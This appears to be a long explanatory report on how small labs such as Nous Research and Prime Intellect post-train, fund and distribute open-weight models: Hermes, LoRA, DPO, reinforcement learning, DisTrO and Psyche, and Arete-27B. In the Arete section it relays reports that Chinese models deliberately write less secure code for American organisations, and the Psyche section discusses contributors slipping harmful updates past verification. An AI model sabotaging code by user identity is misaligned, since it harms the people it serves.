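More training on the same examples doesn't always help. Nous tested the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 3 after each of four passes through its data. Its score on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 76.5 to 86.6, but its average on common-sense and general-knowledge tests fell from 76.9 to 73.6, mostly in the last pass. Nous kept the version from the third pass because it had the best combined score. That was reasonable, but Nous then reported results on many of the same tests, which makes the final scores look slightly better than they should.

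### Teaching a model when to stop

After its first round of training, the 14B version of Hermes 4 reached its 40,960-token limit while still reasoning in 60% of attempts on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Its training examples had been no longer than about 16,000 tokens, so it had little training in ending long reasoning.

Nous gave the model a second round of fine-tuning. The team collected around 300,000 prompts, mainly in science, mathematics and programming, and had the model respond to them. They selected the responses that were still unfinished after 30,000 tokens. Where the model was still reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning section and let the model write its answer. They then trained the model on these examples, counting only the end-of-reasoning marker and the token that ends the response towards the loss. Nous mixed in some of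 the original training examples, with the usual masking, to preserve the model's other skills.

The results below are all percentages. An answer counts as unfinished if the model was still reasoning at the 40,960-token limit.

| Test | Score before | Score after | Unfinished before | Unfinished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.4 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| AIME'25 (mathematics) | 48.7 | 46.8 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
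| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 57.4 | 60.2 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 0.1 |

Training the model to stop almost eliminated unfinished answers but lowered its AIME'25 score by about two points. It may not explain the large gain on LiveCodeBench, though. In an earlier experiment, Nous gave one copy of the model a second round of training without the stopping examples, and its LiveCodeBench score rose even more, to 46.0. The researchers suspected a bug in the first round's software, whose effects the second round may have corrected. The second round also included some longer reasoning examples, which could have helped.

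In the same experiments, Nous tried to make the model stop at 20,000 tokens. When the reasoning counted towards the loss, unfinished answers on GPQA-Diamond rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. Many of the examples contained loops or nonsense, and the researchers think the model learned phrases that lead to more reasoning, such as repeatedly starting a sentence with "Alternatively". Masking the reasoning and training on just the two markers cut unfinished answers to below 1%, but the limit was too tight and the AIME'24 score fell by almost 20 points, so Nous settled on 30,000 tokens.

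### Training an adapter instead

Few developers have 192 B200 GPUs, but with LoRA they can train a model on much less hardware. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to it, and trains only B and A. The inner dimension that B and A share is called the rank. For a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix, a rank-32 adapter trains 327,680 weights, 1.25% as many as the 26.2 million in W.

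Most software multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting that controls how strongly the adapter affects the model. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this version of the formula. Developers normally start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains. BA is then zero, so the model is unchanged when training starts.

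LoRA mainly saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes for each weight it trains, because the software stores the weight, its latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections. For a 27-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 432 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the software stores corrections only for the adapter.

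An adapter for Qwen3.6-27B called *qwen3.6 27b lora 500k da20 t1t3 ep2* has 159 million trained weights, which would need about 2.6 gigabytes of memory by the same rule. Its developer completed the second pass through the training data in 34 minutes on one 80-gigabyte H100 processor. A variant called QLoRA saves even more memory by quantizing the frozen weights, typically to four bits.

In supervised fine-tuning, LoRA usually produces slightly worse results than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several comparisons. Across more than 100 tasks on an older Google model, LoRA scored 1.96 points lower on average. On Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 were worse at learning to follow instructions, but rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. Applying adapters to all the model's main matrices also helps, and another study that did this on LLaMA 7B found no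 difference between the two methods. Results depend on the settings, so a poor adapter doesn't necessarily mean that LoRA was the wrong method.

In 2026, Bad Theory Labs released *BTL-3*, a 934-megabyte, rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-27B. The lab trained it with reinforcement learning for programming and tool use. It reports scores of 88.1% on a 193-problem version of LiveCodeBench and 95.1% on HumanEval, an older programming test. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, takes these scores as a sign that LoRA is still useful in 2026. That may be true, but readers can't tell how much the adapter contributed because the model card gives no scores for the unmodified Qwen, which was already good at programming.

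Two other adapters have more cautious descriptions. *Tiny Pickle v3 Coder* was trained for ten hours on a single H200, using only programming answers that had passed all their tests, and its developer states that it hasn't yet been shown to beat its base model. SwarmDo tested its own adapter for Qwen3.6-27B and found it about as good as the original. SwarmDo did raise the number of solved tasks from 24 to 36 without changing the model, by generating several possible fixes for a bug, running the project's tests and choosing a fix that passed.

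An adapter can also make a model much worse. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes one developer's efforts to make Qwen better at working in Pi, a command-line program. The developer fine-tuned it on about 1,600 recorded task attempts, mostly successful ones by closed models. The recordings included the models' final actions but not their reasoning. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen's score fell from 42.7% to 28.1%. The fine-tuned model made faulty tool calls and got stuck in loops.

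A second attempt used about 1,200 successful recordings from open-weight models, including the models' reasoning, and reached 40.5%. This version broke problems into smaller steps and checked its work more thoroughly, but it often kept investigating until time ran out. It had only one hour per task, while the original model had three. With 89 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so the second version may be as good as the original. The first version was probably worse, so copying a stronger model's actions evidently doesn't guarantee that a smaller model learns how to choose them.

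### Merging models

Merging takes even less compute because it needs no training. If W₁ and W₂ are corresponding weight matrices from two fine-tunes of the same base model, the simplest merge is the weighted average λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂, with λ between 0 and 1. A developer might combine a fine-tune that writes well with another that is good at mathematics. This can work if the weights of both are still close to those of the base model, but otherwise the average may perform worse than either fine-tune.

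Hobbyists published large numbers of merges in 2023 and 2024, partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could try dozens of combinations and keep the one with the best benchmark score. A merge chosen this way can score best partly by luck. Merging has since become much less prominent, and the published recipes for Hermes 4, INTELLECT-3 and NousCoder-14B don't use it. One likely reason is that merging can only combine what existing fine-tunes have learned, while labs now want long reasoning and tool use, which require new training.

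### Preference training

Sometimes it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from such pairs. For each prompt, the developer supplies a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. At the start the two copies are identical, so the part in square brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31.

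Meta used DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing than PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, and gave better results, especially on following instructions. One weakness is that DPO's loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Meta changed the training to prevent this. It also left formatting tokens that appear in both answers out of the loss, because DPO would otherwise push their likelihood both up and down.

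Nous tried DPO on Hermes 3, training a rank-32 adapter instead of the full model. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the starting model, so training without an adapter would have required holding two full copies in memory. With an adapter, the software needs only one copy and can switch the adapter off to get the starting model's probabilities.

DPO added little to supervised fine-tuning. On the 8B version, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.4 to 58.7, and IFEval rose from 66.2 to 66.7, but the score on a group of reasoning tests fell by 1.5 points. For the larger versions, Teknium and colleagues found almost no improvement and released the models without DPO. Different preference pairs might have produced larger gains.

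### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Rejection sampling trains the model only on its successful answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the answers, also uses the failed ones, by making them less likely. The model then attempts more problems with its updated weights, so the training data changes as the model does.

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a fairly simple example, a model post-trained from Qwen3-14B. Nous released the model in January 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *NousCoder-14B*. During training, the model wrote eight Python programs for each contest problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test, often hundreds of them, and −1 if it gave a wrong answer, used more than four gigabytes of memory or took longer than 15 seconds.

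The training software then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Âᵢ, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of the eight programs pass, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Qwen could already solve about 10,000 of the 24,000 training problems every time, so Nous could remove these before training to save compute.

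Training took four days on 48 B200s. Nous's headline result is a rise on LiveCodeBench from 60.79% to 67.87%, but the model used about 80,000 tokens per problem to reach the higher score. With both models limited to about 40,000 tokens, the score rose to 63.35%, and this gain of 2.6 points is the more reliable measure of what training achieved. Nous gives the same score for the original Qwen at both limits, so it may not have tested Qwen separately at the longer one.

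NousCoder's answers also grew quickly to the length limit, and wrong answers grew faster than correct ones. Nous had chosen not to penalise answers that ran past the limit, which probably helped the model use the longer limit later but did not directly discourage long answers. The team tried three versions of the training algorithm, two of them partly to fix this problem. None fixed it, and the three resulting models scored within 0.3 points of each other at the 40,000-token limit.

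Prime Intellect, a start-up that also develops training software, worked on a much larger scale. Its INTELLECT-3 model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. The team started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Z.ai, and fine-tuned it on about 217 billion tokens of examples, with reasoning generated mostly by DeepSeek's R1. A second, smaller stage of fine-tuning covered tool use and long tasks. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, as well as on web research and repairing real software.

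Each step of reinforcement learning used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems and took about 25 minutes. Generating the attempts required far more computing than learning from them, so the team assigned 352 H200 processors to generation and 128 to training. The project, including experiments, used a cluster of 512 H200s for two months.

To save time, some processors generated answers while others trained the model. The generating processors received new weights mid-answer, so a long answer could begin under one version of the model and end under another. This more than doubled the speed but made training less stable. The generation and training software also calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, and such differences could make a run collapse after several days. The team fixed this by ignoring any token for which one probability was less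 than half or more than five times the other.

Z.ai had also post-trained the same base model, so the two versions can be compared fairly directly. Senghaas and colleagues measured 69.3% for INTELLECT-3 on LiveCodeBench and 61.5% for Z.ai's version. On AIME'25 the scores were 88.0% and 82.0%, but on GPQA-Diamond they differed by only about one point. This comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it. But INTELLECT-3 beat its teacher, R1, by almost 15 points on AIME'25, which would be hard to explain by copying alone. On GPQA-Diamond it scored three points lower than R1.

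Scores were still rising when the run ended. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* is the same model after more reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and tool use. In the company's earlier *INTELLECT-2* (2025), outside participants' computers generated the answers while trusted central machines updated the weights.

Smaller groups can use the same software. The experiments in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) used Prime Intellect's training program on a single machine with eight H100s, four for generating answers and four for training. LoRA seems to work particularly well for reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that its adapters can match full training there, even at very low ranks. A reward that only distinguishes success from failure provides at most one bit of information per answer, so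 a small adapter may have enough capacity to store what the model learns.

Reinforcement learning can't make up for a base model that almost never succeeds, because nearly every attempt then gets the same score. *PRISM* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, their scores on AIME'24 and AIME'25 stayed near zero. It produced steady gains when the models were first given extra training on mathematics, programming and science. This is another reason labs care so much about the model they start from, and why INTELLECT-3 went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

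A lab also needs enough problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. NousCoder's developer, a former competitive programmer, estimated that training raised the model's contest rating by about as much as they had raised their own in two years as a teenager. The developer solved around 1,000 problems in those two years, while the model trained on 24,000. They estimated that those 24,000 already include a large share of the suitable contest problems on the internet.

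## Where the money and computing power come from

Teknium and colleagues report that training Hermes 4 on Nvidia's B200 processors took 4,454 processor-hours for the 14B model, 12,864 for the 70B and 71,616 for the 405B, a total of 88,934. If all 192 of Nous's processors worked on one model at a time, the 405B would take about 16 days and the other two less than four days together.

The paper doesn't give a training cost. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, the 88,934 GPU-hours would cost about $356,000, four-fifths of it for the 405B model. This estimate excludes the 14B version's second round of training, failed experiments, data generation and salaries.

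Generating the data may have cost less than training. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, generating the dataset's 19 billion tokens once would cost $38,000. The real cost was probably higher, because DataForge calls a model several times for each example and discards some of the results. Salaries are a bigger expense. Schwartz reports that Nous had about 20 people in April 2025, who would cost $2 million a year even at $100,000 each.

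Costs differ enormously between projects. The table below applies the same assumed price to some other runs, although the three types of processor rent for different amounts.

| Run | Type of training | Processor hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Pickle v3 Coder | Adapter | 10 (H200) | $40 |
| NousCoder-14B | Reinforcement learning | about 4,600 (B200) | $18,000 |
| Hermes 4, all sizes | Supervised fine-tuning | 88,934 (B200) | $356,000 |
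| INTELLECT-3, with experiments | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 740,000 (H200) | $3 million |
| Trinity-Large | Pre-training | about 1.6 million (B300) | $6.5 million |

The Decoder gives a much higher figure for Trinity-Large, roughly $20 million, or half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. That works out at over $12 per processor hour, which seems high for rent alone. The $20 million probably includes other expenses, such as staff, earlier runs and the more than eight trillion tokens of training text that Arcee generated with other models.

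Small labs avoid most of this expense by starting from someone else's model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 280 times as many as Nous used to train Hermes 4 from it. At Nous's training speed, repeating Meta's pre-training would take 20 million B200 hours and cost $80 million at the same assumed price. Free base models are therefore worth far more to these labs than most of the grants and donations they receive.

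### Donations, sponsors and grants

A lone developer can pay to train an adapter themselves or ask for donations. Tom Jobbins, who published quantized models as TheBloke, linked to donation pages from his model cards. He offered donors priority answers to their questions and access to a private Discord room.

Cloud companies have sponsored larger projects. Redmond AI paid for the computing behind Nous Research's first Hermes model, and Nous thanked it on the model card. In late 2024 Nous trained a 15-billion-parameter test model on machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, according to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. The announcement doesn't say whether these companies donated the computing time or sold it. A sponsor gets publicity and a use for processors that might otherwise sit idle.

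In August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) began awarding grants to open-source AI developers. The first recipients included Nous Research, Teknium, Jobbins and Eric Hartford, the developer of Dolphin. The firm took no shares in return and said it wanted developers to continue their work without pressure to make a profit. It still stood to benefit, because it met developers who might later start companies, and the start-ups it had already invested in could use the free models.

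Public and charitable money has mostly gone to groups that pre-train their own models. BigScience depended on the French state's supercomputer. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together pledged $152 million to Ai2 in August 2025. Public funders get models and data that any researcher can study, and Nvidia gets more developers using its processors.

EleutherAI grew without venture capital, and volunteers still start and run projects there. It first used Google's processors and later those of the cloud company CoreWeave. When it became a non-profit in 2023, its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. They got no shares, because a non-profit has none to sell, but some got software and research useful to their businesses.

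The KoboldAI community needs even less money, because its members mainly run models rather than train them. Some lend their home computers to AI Horde, a volunteer network that began as a project for KoboldAI users. Lenders earn points called kudos when their computers answer other people's requests, and these points move their own requests up the queue. This works over ordinary internet connections because each computer can answer a request by itself.

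### Selling hosting and agents

Labs can also charge people to use their models. Nous Research's model card for *Hermes 4.3 36B* lists two places to use the model, Nous's own Portal and an outside hosting service called Chutes. This is a difficult business for a lab that publishes its weights, because other hosts, which didn't pay to develop the model, can run it and charge less.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee income either. According to The Decoder, a preview of Arcee's Trinity processed 3.37 trillion tokens in two months on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. That count doesn't measure how much anyone paid Arcee.

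Prime Intellect is in a stronger position because it also supplies computing power, including the processors for Trinity. Its own open models help advertise its computing and training software, so it can profit from INTELLECT-3 without selling access to the model.

Nous hopes to make money from its agent, Hermes Agent. Dina reports that, by Nous's internal estimates, the agent accounts for about 2.5% of the tokens language models process worldwide. The planned business version would let companies choose models by price and keep their use private. Customers would pay for software and service, which a rival can't offer simply by downloading the weights.

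### Nous Research's investors

Nous has raised about $160 million.

| Round | Amount | Investors | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed rounds, from January 2024 | about $20 million in total | Distributed Global, OSS Capital, North Island Ventures, Delphi Ventures and others | none |
| April 2025 | $50 million | almost entirely Paradigm | $1 billion for its tokens |
| October 2026 | $90 million | Nvidia, Microsoft's M12, Samsung, Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Y Combinator, Menlo Ventures and others | $1.5 billion |

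Nous Research raised $5.2 million in its first seed round, according to *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million*, an entry in CypherHunter's database of cryptocurrency funding. Several of the individual investors ran businesses that stood to gain from good open models. Vipul Ved Prakash's company, Together AI, hosts such models, and Gavin Uberti's company, Etched, designs chips to run them.

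Paradigm, which led the next round, mainly invests in cryptocurrency. Schwartz got the $1 billion figure from an anonymous source and describes it as a "token valuation", which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the project plans to create. These tokens are units of digital currency issued by a project, unrelated to the tokens of text a model reads. If Nous planned to create a billion tokens, each would be worth one dollar, and $50 million would buy 5% of them.

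Unlike a shareholder, a token holder doesn't own part of the company and gets only what the project's rules provide, such as the right to buy computing time. Schwartz doesn't say whether Paradigm also received shares. In April 2025 Nous hadn't decided whether to create its own token or reward people in the existing currency of Solana, a blockchain, so the $1 billion figure was a price for tokens that might never exist.

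This also makes it hard to tell how much Nous's value has risen. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) gave the $1.5 billion figure in July, when Robot Ventures was expected to lead the round, and the Wall Street Journal repeated it in October. Neither report describes it as a token valuation. If investors were pricing shares in 2026 and tokens in 2025, the apparent 50% increase means very little. Nous hasn't confirmed a valuation.

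The two groups of investors probably wanted different things. A network that pays people for computing power would give crypto tokens a practical use, which would suit Paradigm. Nvidia sells processors, Samsung makes memory chips and Microsoft rents out both, so all three benefit when more people run agents. Karan Malhotra, one of Nous's founders, told Schwartz that AI researchers distrust crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift". He argued that Nous still needed crypto to persuade strangers to contribute their processors to training.

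### Why training needs fast connections

Training on strangers' processors is difficult because the machines normally must exchange huge amounts of data. In ordinary data-parallel training, each machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. From these it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to change that weight to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that they may do this several times a second.

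At every training step, each processor sends a gradient, which contains one number for each of the model's parameters. For a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, that is around 2,417 megabytes. According to Galaxy Research's *Decentralized AI Training*, Nvidia's newest processors can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes per second inside a data centre. At that speed, sending the gradient takes about a thousandth of a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need more than three minutes, or over an hour and a half for a 36-billion-parameter model.

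### How DeMo and DisTrO compress the data

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, found that most of this data is redundant. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle work at Nous, and one of their co-authors was Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team. Their method uses momentum, a running total of past gradients in which older ones gradually fade:

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Gₜ is the latest gradient and β, which they set to 0.999, controls how slowly the old ones fade. In DeMo, each machine keeps its own momentum and sends the others only a compressed version. One step works like this:

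1. The machine adds its new gradient to its momentum and divides the result into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. This calculation, which JPEG compression also uses, describes the block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns.
3. It keeps the k largest of the 4,096 values and sends them to the other machines, along with their positions.
4. It subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum. Everything else stays there and can build up until it is large enough to send.
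5. The machines combine the values they have received and reverse the transform. They then move every weight up or down by the same small amount, using only the sign of each resulting number.

Unlike JPEG, which usually discards the finest detail in an image, DeMo keeps the largest values wherever they occur, so no type of change is permanently left out. Without the subtraction in step 4, the machines kept sending nearly the same values and the model learned less well. Subtracting only a fifth of what they had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

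Peng and colleagues trained models of about 0.3 and 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and compared DeMo with AdamW, the usual method. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the larger model scored 47% with DeMo at k = 16 and 43% with AdamW. It also did slightly better with DeMo on two other tests. DeMo cut the data each processor sent per step from 2,417 megabytes to 55, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection could send in under five seconds.

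DeMo sends only one value in 256, but it cuts the data sent 44-fold rather than 256-fold because each value takes about 12 bytes, including its position, while AdamW sends about two bytes per weight. These experiments used small models and only three tests, so they are better evidence that DeMo does not harm a model than that it improves one.

DisTrO is Nous Research's name for a family of methods that extend DeMo. Nous's *Democratizing AI* describes two main additions. First, machines send only whether each selected value is positive or negative, which reduces the data sent by a further factor of three or more. Second, they start the next step while results from the last one are still arriving. Each machine therefore works with slightly outdated weights, but it doesn't have to wait if the results arrive before it finishes calculating.

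Nous Research says DisTrO compresses the data 1,000 to 10,000 times. The lower figure fits Peng and colleagues' DeMo results. With k = 2, the larger model roughly matched AdamW while sending 351 times less data, and sending only the signs would raise this to just over 1,000. Their experiments don't support the upper figure. Even at k = 1, the reduction was about 700-fold, or 2,100-fold with signs, and the HellaSwag score had already fallen below AdamW's.

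*DeToNATION* (2025) points out that DeMo, despite its compression, needs the whole model to fit in each processor's memory. It instead splits the model among nearby processors and compresses only the data that travels between groups of processors. Nous also splits its larger models among several processors, so a contributor to one of those runs needs a powerful machine rather than a single gaming card.

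### How Psyche coordinates and checks contributors

Psyche is the network Nous built to run DisTrO on computers in different places. LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, says in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that people with gaming PCs will be able to take part. A program on the Solana blockchain coordinates the training run and keeps a public record of who is taking part and which stage the run has reached. The training data and updates are far too large for the blockchain, so the machines send them directly to each other.

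Psyche divides training into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Machines can join or leave between epochs, and a new one downloads the latest version of the model from Hugging Face or other participants. The coordinator provides a random number that determines which examples each machine trains on. Each machine calculates its update and shares it. If one stops responding, the others report this, the coordinator removes it, and the remaining machines take over its examples.

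Some machines, picked at random, also act as witnesses. They use a Bloom filter, a compact list that occasionally includes something by mistake, to record whose results they have received. Training continues once enough witnesses have reported. Witnesses check only that a machine has sent something, not that it has done the work properly.

Galaxy Research, part of a company that invests in crypto, says each machine also publishes a hash of its result, "proving the work was done correctly". A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It can show that the file hasn't changed, but a dishonest contributor can also calculate a hash of a useless or harmful update. Blockchains can similarly get computers to agree on what someone submitted, even if some of the computers are dishonest, but this agreement doesn't make the submission good.

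The more direct check is for a second machine to repeat the work and compare results. The results never match exactly, because processors round numbers differently and each copy of the model is slightly different. Nous Research planned to measure their similarity in three ways, since an attacker might fool any one measure. If the network allows too little difference, it will reject honest contributors, but if it allows too much, someone could make small harmful changes over thousands of steps. Nous said that practical verification was "still an open problem".

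Nous Research began by screening contributors itself and said it would open the network to everyone later. In *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds*, a thread on Nous's forum, someone building a home computer asked how to help and was told that Nous was "onboarding groups with 64 H100s for now". Those processors would cost well over a million dollars. Nous has also said that Psyche coordinates its runs with "no human intermediary", which may be true of the software during a run, but not of how contributors were admitted.

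Galaxy Research would call training on Psyche "distributed", because approved organisations provide the machines. It reserves "decentralised" for networks that anyone can join. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a similar distinction between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train over the internet with no central control. Psyche was designed for community training but has so far mostly worked like the large companies' systems, except that its data centres belong to several companies instead of one.

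### Consilience and Hermes 4.3

In May 2025, Nous first used Psyche to start pre-training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on a planned 20 trillion tokens. After the model's errors suddenly increased on several occasions, Nous went back to an earlier copy and added a safeguard that skips unusually large updates. Later that year it moved on to smaller experiments and Hermes, saying it was going "from provability to performance". Nous called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever, but didn't say how many of the 20 trillion tokens the model had been trained on.

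Hermes 4.3 was more manageable because ByteDance had already done the pre-training. Nous Research fine-tuned the 36-billion-parameter model twice, once with AdamW in the usual centralised way and once with DisTrO on Psyche. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in data centres and averaged 144,000 tokens per second. Nous says the run was twice as large as Hermes 4's, which suggests about 115 billion tokens and nine days of training. Processing 20 trillion tokens at the same speed would take more than four years.

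All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Psyche | Centralised | Hermes 4 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| AIME'25 (mathematics) | 69.3 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.8 | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 65.5 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 86.4 | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 69.7 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
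| DROP (reading) | 83.5 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.7 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 96.6 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 17.9 |

The Psyche version scored higher on all 12 tests, by 2.2 points on average. The results suggest that distributed fine-tuning needn't damage a model of this size, but they don't show that training over the internet makes models better. Nous trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The two versions used different optimisers and split the model between processors in different ways, and DisTrO's settings may have suited this data better. Nous also published the centralised version and both sets of test answers, so others can check the comparison.

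The Psyche version scores far below the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 only on SimpleQA, which tests recall of specific facts. Smaller models usually retain fewer facts, and post-training does little to change that.

Nous didn't name the companies that supplied the processors for Hermes 4.3. The processors were in data centres, so the training run didn't test whether people at home can train a model together or whether the Psyche network can catch a dishonest contributor. The run also didn't show that Psyche saves money. Nous says Psyche was about as fast as centralised training, so any saving would have to come from cheaper processors, and Nous hasn't published what it paid.

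Even with better checks, decentralized training projects would struggle to find enough processors. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the computing power used in these projects was growing about twentyfold a year, and that training a frontier model over the internet is technically feasible. But Epoch AI considered the projects unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade. Reinforcement learning may suit home computers better, because machines can generate answers separately, as outside participants' computers did for INTELLECT-2.

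### Whether funding changes what labs do

So far, Nous has kept publishing its models after taking outside money. Since the Paradigm investment, it has released the weights of Hermes 4 and Hermes 4.3, and the weights, training software and logs of NousCoder-14B. Arcee, which also has venture capital, published Trinity for anyone to use. These are only two companies, though, and both have reasons to stay open for now. Free models attract users, and neither company could easily sell a closed model weaker than Claude or GPT.

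Nous's priorities have changed more than its openness. After Hermes 4.3, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page lists NousCoder-14B, then a mathematics model made with a partner, then the agent. The introduction to a job advertisement, Nous Research's *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, describes the company as "well known for creating Hermes Agent" and doesn't mention the Hermes models. The agent is more popular than the latest Hermes model. Hugging Face counted 1,831 downloads of Hermes 4.3 in one month, excluding quantized copies, while people have cloned the agent more than 24 million times since February 2026.

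The 2026 investors don't seem to have caused this change, because Nous released the agent eight months before it closed the round. By July, The Block had linked investors' interest to the agent's popularity with developers. The money does make the change harder to reverse, because Nous raised it to build a business version of the agent. A researcher at Nous who wants to spend several months on a new Hermes model now has to compete with that product for staff and processors.

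The influence of crypto investors is harder to judge. They first invested in Nous in January 2024, before the company had published DeMo or announced Psyche, so they may have encouraged it to use a blockchain. But Malhotra told Schwartz that the founders already had a background in crypto and were reluctant to use it until they had found a way to train over the internet. Investors may therefore have chosen Nous because they expected it to use a blockchain. Galaxy Research notes that Psyche's software can run without one, so Nous's choice of Solana was not purely technical.

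A lack of money can also limit what a lab releases, as when Arcee had to publish a less finished version of Trinity than it had planned.

None of these arrangements makes a lab fully independent. Nous can choose its own training data, but it relies on Nvidia for processors and investment, on data centres for Psyche and on larger companies for base models. It has also researched its dependence on Chinese base models. After announcing the $90 million round, Nous published an experiment that post-trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to reinforce Western values.

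## Changing a model's values and refusals

Nous Research released an experiment called Arete-27B in November 2026. It aimed to keep Qwen3.8-27B's abilities and change its answers on subjects where the Chinese government has an official position, whereas most fine-tunes aim to make a model more capable. The Hermes models change how often a model refuses requests. In both projects, a small lab replaced another company's decisions about a model's behaviour with its own.

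### Why Nous retrained Qwen

AI companies in China must follow content rules, some of them political, and their models often reflect these rules. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having no memory of Tiananmen Square. This makes some businesses reluctant to use Chinese models. In a post quoted on Willison's blog, Nathan Lambert writes that people vastly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because of where the models come from. Some of these companies might accept a fine-tune, but any that ban all Chinese models would presumably ban Arete too.

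Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives a broader reason. Nous says the leading labs have very similar worldviews, so agents built on their models could "fail in a correlated way". It argues that open weights reduce this risk, as long as labs like itself retrain them. It also cites reports that Chinese models write less secure code when the work appears to be for an American organisation.

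PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), a write-up on a Korean developers' forum, points out that the organisations behind these reports have their own interests. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton recommends banning untrusted AI models from the US government and critical infrastructure, and Hirundo promotes its own technology for removing such tendencies from a model's weights. Nous tested Arete's political answers but not the security of its code, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining makes the code more secure.

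### The 803-prompt test

Nous built the test before training the model. It has 803 prompts about freedom of expression, state ideology, the state and the free market, education, surveillance and data privacy, democracy, and the environment. Of these, 564 are questions about documented facts and 222 test whether the model accepts the official interpretation of an event. The other 17 are worded to rule out an evasive answer. Each prompt comes with two to four facts that a good answer should include, taken from a translated law, a news article or a research report.

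Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, judges the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It marks each required fact as stated, missed or contradicted, which gives a fact score:

- 5 if the answer states every fact
- 4 if it misses exactly one
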